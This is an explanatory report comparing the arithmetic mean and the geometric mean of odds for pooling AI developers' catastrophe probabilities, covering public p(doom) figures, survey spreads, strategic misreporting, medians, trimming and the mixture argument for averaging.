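# Arithmetic mean or geometric mean of odds: how to pool small probabilities of AI catastrophe

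## Which estimates would be pooled, and for what decision?

Pooling probabilities, also called opinion pooling or forecast aggregation, means combining several people's probabilities for the same event into one. A pooling rule is the formula used to combine them. This report compares two rules. The arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities and divides by their number. The geometric mean of odds averages on a different scale, which the next few paragraphs explain. The results are almost the same when the probabilities are close together, but differ a lot when they are small and far apart. For 0.1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 5.05% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.04%.

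The gap between the two pooling methods matters for artificial intelligence because the people building the most capable systems disagree about how dangerous the next steps are, and some of those steps are irreversible. A step might be training a model far more capable than any before it, or publishing such a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), which nobody can recall once others have copied them. Suppose five developers could each take the step, and each gives a catastrophe estimate, the probability that the step leads to a defined catastrophe within a defined period. Somebody then has to pool the five estimates and compare the result with a go or no-go threshold, the pooled probability above which nobody takes the step.

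No such procedure seems to exist yet, though events in September 2026 brought it closer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hinted that the leading companies might coordinate on safety. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed permanent outside reviewers inside AI companies to oversee risk assessments. Either arrangement could give someone several estimates of the same step.

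### Probability, odds and log odds

If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 10% gives odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9, meaning one case in which the event happens for every nine in which it doesn't. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1+o). Log odds are the logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a probability of 50%, where the odds are 1, and become more and more negative as the probability approaches zero.

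| Probability | Odds | Odds as a decimal | Log odds (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.0010 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 0.0101 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 0.1111 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 | 0 |

A small probability and its odds are nearly the same number, so switching to odds changes little until you take the logarithm. The gap between 0.1% and 1% is less than one percentage point, while the gap between 10% and 50% is 40 points. In log odds, the two gaps are almost equal, at 2.31 and 2.20. The difference between 0.1% and 1% therefore has little effect on an average of probabilities, but it affects an average of log odds about as much as the difference between 10% and 50% does.

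### What developers have said in public

The best-known estimate from the head of an AI company is Amodei's. On 17 September 2025 an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. He said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). A year later, Shontell's *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026) gave Amodei's figure as 10% to 25%. Published figures also differ for Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models. Shontell gives 10% to 20%, Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives "around 20%", and Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) gives 10% to 30%.

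In September 2026 an estimate from someone less senior drew a much bigger reaction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the same company, supported him in a post on X. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

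Altman has declined to give any figure. On Capitol Hill on 30 July, he called the odds "very low" and refused to offer even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). In the interview with Shontell six weeks later, which Bloomberg quoted, he called a 10% risk that AI wipes out humanity by the end of the decade "unacceptable". He also said, according to Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”*, that he did not know how anyone could arrive at such an estimate and that the responsibility was the same "whether it's 10 or eight or six".

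Google DeepMind's leaders have also given few numbers. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis told an audience in San Francisco in December 2025 that the risks of something going seriously wrong were in sight, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reports that in Dublin on 14 October 2026 he called the year's hacking incidents by AI agents "early warning shots" and said that bigger ones could follow within a year or two, but it includes no probability from him. Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief AI readiness officer, came closest to giving a number. Basir (2026), in *Can AI cause human extinction?*, reports her view that the risk is "not zero" and that numerical estimates are "just guessing".

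Pooling the public figures as they stand would overstate the odds that developers believe in, whatever rule one applied. Most people who state a number state a high one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) summarised the odds then in circulation as 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. Altman, the developer who thinks the odds are low, has called them "very low" without giving a number, so a pool would leave out his view.

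These figures concern AI as a whole over years or decades, so none of them is a catastrophe estimate in the sense defined above. No developer seems to have published a probability for one defined training run or release. Companies describe the risks of particular steps in words instead. Anthropic's 2026 risk ratings use "very low" and "low". Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* paraphrases Altman as ruling out an existential threat from his company's current flagship model. Amodei said that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for its model Claude to build successive frontier models on its own, without meaningful human supervision or understanding, according to Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?*. That judgement is about a reasonably specific action, but it has no number attached. "Very low" could mean one in a thousand to one reader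 and one in thirty to another, and that difference is most of the spread that a pooling rule would have to reconcile.

The pair 0.1% and 10% is therefore an illustration, though a plausible one. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* listed 0.1%, 10% and even 100% among the figures people in the AI world had offered in late 2026.

### How wide the disagreement is

Individual quotations are a poor guide to how much estimates vary, because journalists seek out the extremes. Scribner's list runs from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist at 99.99%, to Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, who considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". But estimates also vary widely in surveys, where many people answer the same question.

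In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and forecasters estimated threats to humanity. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests) put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Shendruk reports that the highest median of any group was 4.75%, from specialists in existential risk generally, and that in nearly every group individual answers ranged from 0% to about 75%. Estimates therefore varied far more within a single group than between the group medians, which differed by roughly a factor of ten.

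Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* describes expert answers from 2022 that range from 0.1% to 100%, spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If they were spread exactly evenly, the median would be about 3.2%, the logarithmic midpoint of the range, and the arithmetic mean would be about 14.5%. The mean would be more than four times the median because a respondent at 80% adds eight hundred times as much to the sum as a respondent at 0.1%.

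Real surveys show the same gap. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that regularly polls AI researchers, asked about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within a hundred years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. Hanania also cites a December 2024 survey, apparently the group's newest, in which a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less, half answered 10% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more, some of them 100%. From those quartiles alone, the mean could be anywhere between 9% and 34%, depending mainly on how the highest quarter of answers are spread between 25% and 100%.

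Shendruk concludes that nobody should combine these numbers. In her view, no data support them, so averaging merely turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". The AI Impacts researchers themselves wrote that there were signs that their respondents "are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we ask". Some of the forecasters share her doubts about the numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a figure "is really just making a wild guess".

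The criticism of the inputs is largely right, and no pooling rule can fix them. But a developer must still decide whether to start the training run, and in doing so it judges whether the risk is acceptable, with or without a number. Even Altman, who doubts that anyone can estimate the risk, calls 10%, 8% and 6% all too much, which implies a threshold on the probability scale. Writing the number down at least lets other people see the judgement and dispute it. Bad estimates are a reason to trust the pooled result less, and perhaps to set the threshold lower, but they aren't a reason to prefer one pooling rule over another.

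### When two estimates can go into one pool

A pooling rule applies to several probabilities *of the same event*, but the public figures differ in at least three ways: the event, the period and the action assumed.

The estimates differ most obviously in the event they cover. Scribner notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation, or humanity's loss of control over society, to others. Amodei's 25% covers things going "really, really badly", while Hubinger's figure covers the death of every human. A broader event is always at least as probable as a narrower one inside it, so two people with identical beliefs could report 25% and 10% if they had different events in mind. Scribner also reproduces results from a survey by MIT and University of Queensland researchers, who asked about catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 and got an average of about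 21% for dangerous AI capabilities. That is far higher than the tournament's 3%, but "catastrophic harm" is a much lower bar than extinction.

Reports misstate the period an estimate covers just as easily. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which in September 2026 means until 2036. A few lines after quoting him, Shendruk restates this as a chance that AI destroys us by 2030. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has "this decade", while the article below it has the longer period. (L'Express attributes the 10% to Coxon.) According to Basir, Hinton's 10% to 20% covers thirty years. If the danger is the same every year, 10% over ten years corresponds to about 27% over thirty, and Hinton's range comes to between 3.5% and 7.2% per decade. On that assumption he is clearly more optimistic than Hubinger, although a list of p(doom)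 values would show their figures side by side. The assumption is surely wrong in detail, since most people who worry about AI expect the risk to be concentrated around particular advances, but the two figures can't be compared without some assumption of this kind.

The assumed action is harder to spot, because people rarely state it. One reader commented on Hanania's article that some of the optimistic forecasts must already allow for governments banning or curbing the technology. Such a forecaster may think AI is unlikely to kill everyone because somebody will stop the dangerous step. That forecast is the wrong number for deciding whether to take the step. If a forecaster believes that the step has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, that not taking it carries no risk, and that there is an even chance of a ban, then their overall forecast should be 5%, but the number that belongs in the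 pool is 10%. Every developer has to give an estimate that assumes the step goes ahead with the same safeguards.

Two estimates can appear to disagree widely only because one covers a single step in AI development and the other covers AI as a whole. Suppose one developer expects the industry to take a hundred comparable steps and gives each a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, provided that the earlier ones went well. The total risk is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, which is very close to the estimate of another developer who says 10% for AI as a whole. Pooling 0.1% with 10% would be a mistake, because the first is the risk per step and the second is the total risk.

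Even with identical wording, some mismatch will remain. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that any estimate of AI doom is affected by uncertainty about the options and about which states of the world are possible. Two developers can accept the same definition of catastrophe and still have different lists of routes to it in mind. Asking each developer to write down the routes it considered would at least make these differences visible.

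### Five risks are not five opinions

So far each developer has rated the same step. In practice, a developer knows its own system best and may well rate only that system. Five developers' estimates would then describe five different events, but everyone else needs to know how likely it is that *at least one* of the systems causes a catastrophe.

Let the risks be 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%, and suppose that they are independent, so that one system's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance that all five turn out safe is the product of the separate chances of safety:

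0.999 × 0.997 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.90 ≈ 0.861

The remaining probability, about 13.9%, is the chance of at least one catastrophe. It can't be an average of the five numbers, because it is higher than the largest of them. Their arithmetic mean is 2.88%, so a panel that averaged them instead of combining them this way would understate the danger almost fivefold.

Independence is doubtful here, since developers use similar methods and could share the same blind spot, but the total must lie between 10% and 14.4% however the failures are related. It would be 10%, the largest single risk, if any flaw that caused a safer system to fail also caused every riskier one to fail. If no two systems could fail together, the total would be the sum of the five risks, 14.4%. No average of the five risks can exceed 10%, the lowest possible total.

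Having several developers also creates a problem when they all assess the same step. Suppose the five numbers are now estimates of the risk from one training run, any of the five developers could carry it out alone, and each would go ahead if its own estimate were below 1%. The developers at 0.1% and 0.3% would go ahead even if the others objected. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can act alone, the most optimistic tends to decide. This can happen even when every estimate is honest, because the lowest of several error-prone estimates is likely to be too low. If the true risk were above the limit and each of the five developers independently had a one-in-five chance of underestimating it badly enough to proceed, the chance that at least one would proceed is 67%. Pressure to go first makes the problem worse. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the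 race is dangerous* describes leaders who admit that the technology could be catastrophic while they race to make it more powerful. A pooled estimate helps only if every developer able to take the step agrees beforehand to abide by it.

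## How does each rule work, and which estimate drives the result?

Once the developers agree on the event, the period and the safeguards, each hands in one probability and the rest is arithmetic. For n probabilities, the arithmetic mean, which the literature also calls the linear pool, is

A = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The geometric mean of odds, also called the logarithmic pool, takes a few more steps. Turn each probability into odds, multiply the odds together, take the n-th root of the product, and convert the result back into a probability. With o₁ to oₙ standing for the developers' odds:

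O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

G = O / (1 + O)

Multiplying numbers and taking a root amounts to averaging their logarithms, so this rule is an ordinary average of log odds.

The arithmetic mean of 0.1% and 10% is 10.1% divided by two, or 5.05%. To take the geometric mean of odds, we first convert the probabilities to odds of 1/999 and 1/9. Their product is 1/8,991, and the square root of that is about 1/94.8, which corresponds to a probability of 1/95.8, or 1.04%. Averaging the log odds gives the same result, since −6.91 and −2.20 average to −4.55, the log odds of 1.04%. The arithmetic mean is therefore the midpoint on the probability scale, and the geometric mean of odds is the midpoint on the log-odds scale. Either formula can give some developers more weight than others, but equal weights are the natural starting point.

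People sometimes confuse the geometric mean of odds with the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves. For 0.1% and 10%, the latter is √(0.001 × 0.1), or exactly 1%, which is close to the 1.04% from the geometric mean of odds. But the probabilities it gives for an event and its opposite don't generally add up to 100%. The developers put the probability of no catastrophe at 99.9% and 90%, which have a geometric mean of 94.8%, so the total is only 95.8%. With 10% and 90%, the formula gives a 30% chance that the event happens and a 30% chance that it doesn't. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, write the logarithmic pool as the geometric mean of the probabilities multiplied by a constant that makes the results add up to 1. Here that means dividing 1% by 95.8%, which gives 1.04% again, so the corrected formula and the geometric mean of odds are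 the same rule.

### Changing one estimate at a time

The five developers' estimates for one training run, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%, have an arithmetic mean of 2.88%. The highest estimate accounts for 69% of their sum, and the three lowest together account for less than 10%. The geometric mean of odds is 1.00%, almost the same as the median (the middle estimate), because the estimates are nearly evenly spaced on the log-odds scale.

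| Change to the five estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.88% | 1.00% | 1% |
| 10% becomes 50% | 10.88% | 1.54% | 1% |
| 10% becomes 99.99% | 20.88% | 8.99% | 1% |
| 0.1% becomes 0.001% | 2.86% | 0.40% | 1% |
| 0.1% becomes 0% | 2.86% | 0% | 1% |

The highest estimates largely determine the arithmetic mean, and the lowest hardly affect it. If the most optimistic developer lowered their estimate from one in a thousand to one in a trillion, the average would fall by only 0.02 percentage points. This is reasonable if exactly one of the developers is right and nobody knows which, but much less reasonable if the highest estimate was made carelessly.

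The geometric mean of odds responds to proportional changes in the estimates. Doubling the lowest estimate, from 0.1% to 0.2%, raises the pool from 1.00% to 1.15%, and doubling the highest, from 10% to 20%, raises it to 1.17%. Each developer has about the same influence, which is why the result usually stays near the middle. But nothing limits how far one developer can move it. With five developers, dividing any one small estimate by 100 divides the pool by about 2.5 (the fifth root of 100), and each further division by 100 does the same. An estimate of exactly 0% makes the product of the odds zero, so the pool is 0% whatever the other four developers believe. An estimate of 100% likewise forces the pool to 100%, and if one developer says 0% and another says 100%, the formula has no answer. People do give estimates of 0%, as some did in the 2022 tournament.

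Neyman and Roughgarden use a two-forecaster case to show how much one tiny probability can worsen a logarithmic pool. One forecaster says 50%, the other gives a probability close to zero, and the event happens. If the second forecast is one in 485 million, the equally weighted pool is about one in 22,000. They measure the error by the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better. The pool scores 10, while the 50% forecast alone scores 0.69. Neyman and Roughgarden avoid this problem by assuming that forecasters are calibrated, meaning that events they call 10% likely happen 10% of the time. A forecaster who says one in 485 million must then have very strong evidence. Nobody can check that assumption against a track record for AI catastrophe, so there has to be some other reason to give a tiny estimate so much influence.

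### How the gap grows with disagreement

For two small estimates there is a short formula for how much the rules differ. Call the smaller estimate p and the larger one rp, so that r is the ratio between them. The arithmetic mean is p(1 + r)/2. Small probabilities and their odds are nearly equal, so the geometric mean of odds is close to √(p × rp), which is p√r. Dividing the arithmetic mean by the geometric one gives

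A/G ≈ (1 + r) / (2√r) = ½(√r + 1/√r) = cosh(½ ln r)

where cosh, the hyperbolic cosine, is the average of eˣ and e⁻ˣ, and e to the power ½ ln r is just √r.

When the developers' estimates differ twofold, the factor is 1.06 and the choice of rule hardly matters. The factor rises to about 1.7 when they differ tenfold, 5 when they differ a hundredfold and 16 when they differ a thousandfold. For large r, it is roughly half the square root of r. For estimates of 0.1% and 10%, the true factor is 4.8 instead of 5 because the odds for a 10% probability are noticeably larger than 10%.

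Since p cancels out, the factor depends on how much the developers disagree, not on how dangerous they think the step is. The gap is fivefold whether two developers estimate 0.001% and 0.1% or 0.1% and 10%. The superforecasters' and AI experts' medians from the 2022 tournament differ by a factor of about eight, so their arithmetic mean is about 1.6 times as high as the result from the geometric mean of odds.

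### What a developer could gain by misreporting

The analysis so far assumes that the estimates are honest, but a developer that wants to take the step gains from a low pooled probability, and a competitor that wants to hold the developer back gains from a high one. Dishonest estimates can distort the result of each rule in a different way.

Suppose a step may go ahead only if the pooled probability is below 0.5%, and the pooling rule is the geometric mean of odds. Honest reports give 1.00%, so nobody may proceed. If the developer at 0.1% reports 0.001% instead, the pooled probability falls to 0.40% and the step goes ahead. The same developer could bring it down to 0.1% by reporting about one in 100 million. Under the arithmetic mean, the developer would have almost no influence, since even a report of zero leaves the pooled probability at 2.86%.

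The arithmetic mean is more vulnerable to inflated estimates. A developer that believes the probability is 10% but wants to stop a rival can report 50% and raise the pooled estimate from 2.88% to 10.88%. Raising it to 5% takes a report of only 20.6%, compared with 99.8% under the geometric mean of odds.

I would expect the low lie to be the harder one to catch, and the reason is partly psychological. — 

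Readers immediately question a claim of 99.8%, but one in 100 million looks much like any other small number, and there is no record of past catastrophes that could refute it.

Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, work out what happens under the arithmetic mean when every participant exaggerates, rather than just one. They assume that each participant wants the result to be as close as possible to its own honest number and knows what the others want. A participant who finds the average too high then reports 0%, and one who finds it too low reports whatever number would correct it, up to 100%. Most reports therefore end up at 0% or 100%. French employers behave similarly when they pay a compulsory training tax, which works as a weighted average of their wishes. They may divide the tax among several schools but typically give it all to one.

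The process settles where nobody can gain by changing only their own report, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Renault and Trannoy prove that the outcome is unique and give a formula for it. With five equally weighted participants, the outcome is the median of their five honest estimates and four fixed numbers (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%). For the five estimates above, that median is 10%. The four developers with the lower estimates report zero, the developer with the highest reports 50%, and the average is the 10% that the highest developer wanted. Honest averaging would have given 2.88%. Real people may not exaggerate that much. In a laboratory experiment by Marchese and Montefiori, which Renault and Trannoy cite, the results fell between the honest outcome and the strategic one.

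### Floors and caps

The simplest way to limit the effect of a tiny report is to set a floor. If the organiser treats anything below 0.01% as 0.01%, a zero no longer makes the pooled estimate zero, and the developer at 0.1% can, by reporting less, lower the geometric mean of odds from 1.00% to no less than 0.63%. The equivalent for the arithmetic mean is a cap on high reports.

The floor and the cap both discard information. Under a floor of 0.01%, an estimate of one in a million made on excellent grounds counts the same as a typed zero, and if all five developers had such grounds, the pool would still come out at 0.01%. A cap of 20% would hide the difference between a developer that is worried and one that is nearly certain of disaster, and that difference matters before an irreversible step. Someone also has to choose the limits, and a floor of 0.1% would produce different decisions from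 a floor of 0.0001%.

### The median and Moulin's theorem

Replacing both averages with the median is an old idea. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton complained that simple averaging "assigns voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019, *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*). If one developer in five misreports while the others give the estimates above, the median stays in the range from 0.3% to 3%, whatever the false number is.

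The economist Hervé Moulin gave the median a firmer basis in 1980. His theorem concerns people who must settle on one number between 0 and 1. It assumes that their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite value and never benefits when the result moves further from it in either direction. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a better result by reporting a false favourite. *Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) restates Moulin's result. A rule that treats all n participants alike and returns their common value whenever they agree is strategy-proof exactly when it takes the median of their n reports and n − 1 fixed numbers. Later researchers call these fixed numbers phantom voters.

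Neither the arithmetic mean nor the geometric mean of odds has this form, so neither is strategy-proof. The plain median of five reports does, with two phantoms at 0% and two at 100% that cancel out. Moving phantoms from 0% to 100% gives more cautious rules that are still strategy-proof. With one phantom at 0% and three at 100%, the rule selects the second-highest report, which is 3% in the example. With all four at 100%, it selects the highest. These rules suit an organiser who fears a missed warning more than a needless delay.

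Laraki and Varloot study cases where the organiser can't pay experts for accuracy because the event lies far in the future or the consequences of a bad decision may be catastrophic. They consider decisions that depend on whether the probability of exceeding some level of harm is high enough. For example, developers could each give one probability of more than a million deaths and another of more than a billion. Taking the median at each level keeps the pooled probabilities consistent with each other, and no developer can move any of them closer to its own view by misreporting.

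The assumption about preferences makes the argument weaker when it is applied to AI developers. Under Moulin's theorem, participants do best by honestly reporting the result they want, which may differ from what they believe. A developer that thinks the risk is 3% but wants to go ahead anyway prefers a result of zero, so under the median it does best to report zero. The median limits what that developer can achieve alone, but it can't make the developer reveal the 3%. If three of the five want to proceed whatever the risk, and so report zero, the median is zero.

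Even with honest reports, the median loses a lot of information because it uses the order of the estimates and ignores how far apart they are. If three developers estimate 0.1% and two estimate 50%, the median is 0.1%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.56% and the arithmetic mean gives 20.06%. Few people would start a training run based on the 0.1% figure if they knew that two of the five developers put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. With only two developers, there is no middle estimate. The usual convention is to take the point halfway between the two, which again requires choosing a scale, such as probability or log odds.

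Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, compares the average with the median when committee members have private information and report strategically. If that information is uniformly distributed, the average does better, provided the organiser chooses the permitted range of reports optimally. This is a limited argument for keeping the average and using floors and caps, because estimates of AI catastrophe are nowhere near uniform on the probability scale, and Rosar's extension to other distributions needs a large committee.

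### Trimming the extremes

A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, which makes it a compromise between the average and the median. Several sports treat judges' scores this way. LIBOR, once the main benchmark for lending between banks, was a trimmed mean that left out the top and bottom quarters of the submitted rates. Dropping 0.1% and 10% from the five estimates leaves an average of 1.43%.

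Trimming prevents developers at either extreme from changing the result by making their reports more extreme. It does much less to stop developers in the middle from changing it. If the developer at 1% reports 50% instead, the organiser discards the 50% but keeps the 10% that would otherwise have been discarded, so the trimmed mean rises from 1.43% to 4.43%.

Louis and colleagues show that this incentive persists until trimming leaves only the median. In their model, with or without trimming, participants whose honest estimates are below the eventual result report 0%, and those whose estimates are above it report 100%. With trimming, almost any outcome is stable against one person acting alone, because if everybody reports the same number, a lone dissenter's report gets discarded. They therefore look for outcomes that no group could improve on by changing its reports together. For five participants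 and one report trimmed at each end, that outcome is the median of the five honest estimates and four phantoms at 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. With the estimates above, it is 3%.

The formula for the arithmetic mean also applies to the geometric mean of odds, which is an average on the log-odds scale, as long as a floor and a cap bound that scale. The strategic results below again assume that each developer wants the pooled estimate to be close to its own honest estimate.

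| Rule | Honest reports | Strategic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.88% | 10% |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 1.43% | 3% |
| Median | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds, reports limited to 0.01%–99.99% | 1.00% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds, reports limited to 0.01%–50% | 1.00% | 1% |

The last two rows differ only in the cap. The cap affects none of the honest estimates, but it changes the strategic outcome by a factor of three because it limits how much the worried developers can offset those reporting the floor.

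Louis and colleagues also tested their theory in a laboratory, where groups of five chose a number using the plain mean, a trimmed mean that dropped the highest and lowest reports, or the median. As predicted, more trimming moved the results towards the median participant's preferred number. People misreported about as much under the trimmed mean as under the plain one, though those who exaggerated stayed somewhat closer to their true preferences. The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), still reports that people keep polarising under all but the most extreme trimming.

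Evidence from outside the laboratory is more encouraging. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, examined 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, in which judges mark each run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, the organisers averaged all five judges' scores. They then moved to panels of six or seven judges and dropped the highest and lowest scores. Before the change, judges gave athletes from their own country 0.43 points more than the other judges did in men's competitions and 0.58 more in women's. Afterwards the gap was −0.10 for men and 0.21 for women, and the remaining favouritism was not statistically significant in most tests.

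Krumer and colleagues suggest that trimming could work better than the theory implies because judges care about their reputations. The official results show the discarded scores crossed out, so everyone can see which judges gave them, and a judge whose scores are often discarded may lose future appointments. An organiser could copy that by publishing every developer's estimate and marking the ones it dropped, but it is much less clear that this would restrain a developer. Bias stands out in ski judging because each judge scores hundreds of runs alongside colleagues who usually land within a few points. Developers would rate only a handful of steps, their honest estimates would differ by a factor of a hundred, and they would have far more money at stake.

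The organiser can cheat too, by setting the weights after seeing the forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden point out that this can produce nearly any result between the forecasts. For example, with forecasts of 90% and 50%, the right weights make the logarithmic pool 70%, the same as the arithmetic mean. With forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, weights chosen afterwards could put the pool anywhere between the two under either rule. To prevent this, the developers would have to fix the weights, the floor, the cap and the rule itself before anyone opens the estimates.

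## When is the arithmetic mean correct?

The arithmetic mean is exactly right in one situation, when one of the n developers has the right estimate, the others' estimates add nothing to it, and each developer is equally likely to be the one who is right. This is a mixture, in which exactly one of several estimates applies and nobody knows which.

Write C for the catastrophe and Rᵢ for the case in which developer i is right. The law of total probability gives the chance of C as a sum over these cases, each contributing its own chance multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it holds:

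P(C) = P(R₁) × P(C given R₁) + … + P(Rₙ) × P(C given Rₙ)

Every P(Rᵢ) is 1/n, and the chance of catastrophe given that developer i is right is simply that developer's estimate, pᵢ. So

P(C) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

which is the arithmetic mean. If some developers are more likely to be right than others, their chances of being right replace 1/n and the result is a weighted mean.

The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument and adds the condition that you must still have no idea which expert is the good one *after* seeing their estimates. If an estimate of 0% or 99.99% makes you doubt the expert who gave it, the experts are no longer equally likely to be the good one.

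A critic of one AI risk forecast illustrated the mixture with coins. A fair coin decides which of two other coins you toss, one that lands heads 99% of the time or one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance of heads is 50%. The geometric mean of odds also gives 50%, because odds of 99:1 and 1:99 cancel, so the example only counts against the geometric mean of the raw probabilities, which gives 9.9%. The arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds give different answers if the coins instead land heads 10% and 0.1% of the time. In 10,000 rounds, you would toss each coin about 5,000 times and get about 500 heads from the first and 5 from the second. The total of 505 heads, or 5.05%, matches the arithmetic mean, whereas the geometric mean of odds predicts 104 heads.

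The same critic described a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, where the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability. The arithmetic mean is 25%, which implies an average gain of $5 per bet. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 9.0%, which implies an average loss of about $11. Someone who took many such bets would find the arithmetic mean correct.

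### Two risk figures from one survey

The criticized forecast was *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by Alex Bates, a winner of a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (Good Ventures, *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*, 2023). Bates asked 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk for the probabilities of six steps, all of which would have to happen for an out-of-control AI to take power from humanity permanently. A computer then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

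Bates's headline figure, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 results. Their arithmetic mean is about 9.65%. Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund, which had said that a probability as low as 3% would substantially change its direction. The choice of pooling rule therefore determined whether the result counted as a major finding.

Bates describes the simulations as worlds we might be living in. If that is right, they form a mixture and the arithmetic mean is the right summary. The essay's own results rule out 1.6% as the overall risk, because the risk was 50% or higher in about 5% of the simulations, and those alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points.

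Bates took the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when simple estimates predict many. Averages can mislead there. Bates quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's illustration, in which God tosses a coin and makes either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, yet half the time there are none. The average misleads because it is an average of counts, while the question is whether any civilisations exist. Averaging probabilities doesn't have this problem. If a risk is equally likely to be 3% or 33%, the overall risk is 18%.

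The spread does matter to anyone who can find out more before acting. Bates later compared the problem to owning a house that has a 50% chance of fire each year if a certain bad electrician wired it and a 1% chance if someone else did. The owner should find out who did the wiring. Until then, if the two cases are equally likely, the chance of a fire this year is 25.5%.

Another problem with the simulation, which affects both rules, is that it combines different respondents' answers at random. One reader imagined a respondent who gives 10% for each of the six steps and another who gives 99% for each. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. If the computer mixes their answers, the arithmetic mean of the results is only 0.545⁶, or 2.6%. Mixing makes sense if the two are equally likely to be right about each step separately, but much less sense if one is generally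 right about AI and the other generally wrong. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the arithmetic mean rose to about 17.3% and the geometric mean to about 2.3%.

### Ord's argument from payoffs

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, argued for the arithmetic mean in terms of decisions. He was replying to Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who in 2021 recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default. Suppose you can choose between a sure 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with some probability and otherwise nothing. One expert puts that probability at 10% and another at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth 25.25, so you should take it. With the geometric mean of odds, the gamble is worth only about 5, so you should take the sure 10.

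Ord then lowered the second expert's estimate to one in a billion. The arithmetic mean barely changes, and the gamble is still worth 25. Under the geometric mean of odds, its value falls to about 0.005, so even a prize of 500,000 would make it worth less than the sure 10. If the second expert says zero, no prize is large enough to justify the gamble. Ord found this crazy. He argued that when one of two experts gives a 10% chance of winning 500,000, you should take the gamble however low the other expert's estimate is.

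The argument applies equally to losses. If a training run brings a benefit of 10 and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 500, the run has an expected value of −15.25 under the arithmetic mean and about +4.8 under the geometric mean of odds.

Expected value is proportional to probability, so averaging the experts' probabilities gives the same answer as averaging the gamble's expected value according to each expert. Here, the values of 50 and 0.5 average to 25.25. But this doesn't prove that the experts' values should get equal weight. Ord said that he usually thinks of such cases as mixtures, and his conclusion depends on that. Someone who thinks the second expert has strong evidence won't find a value below 10 crazy.

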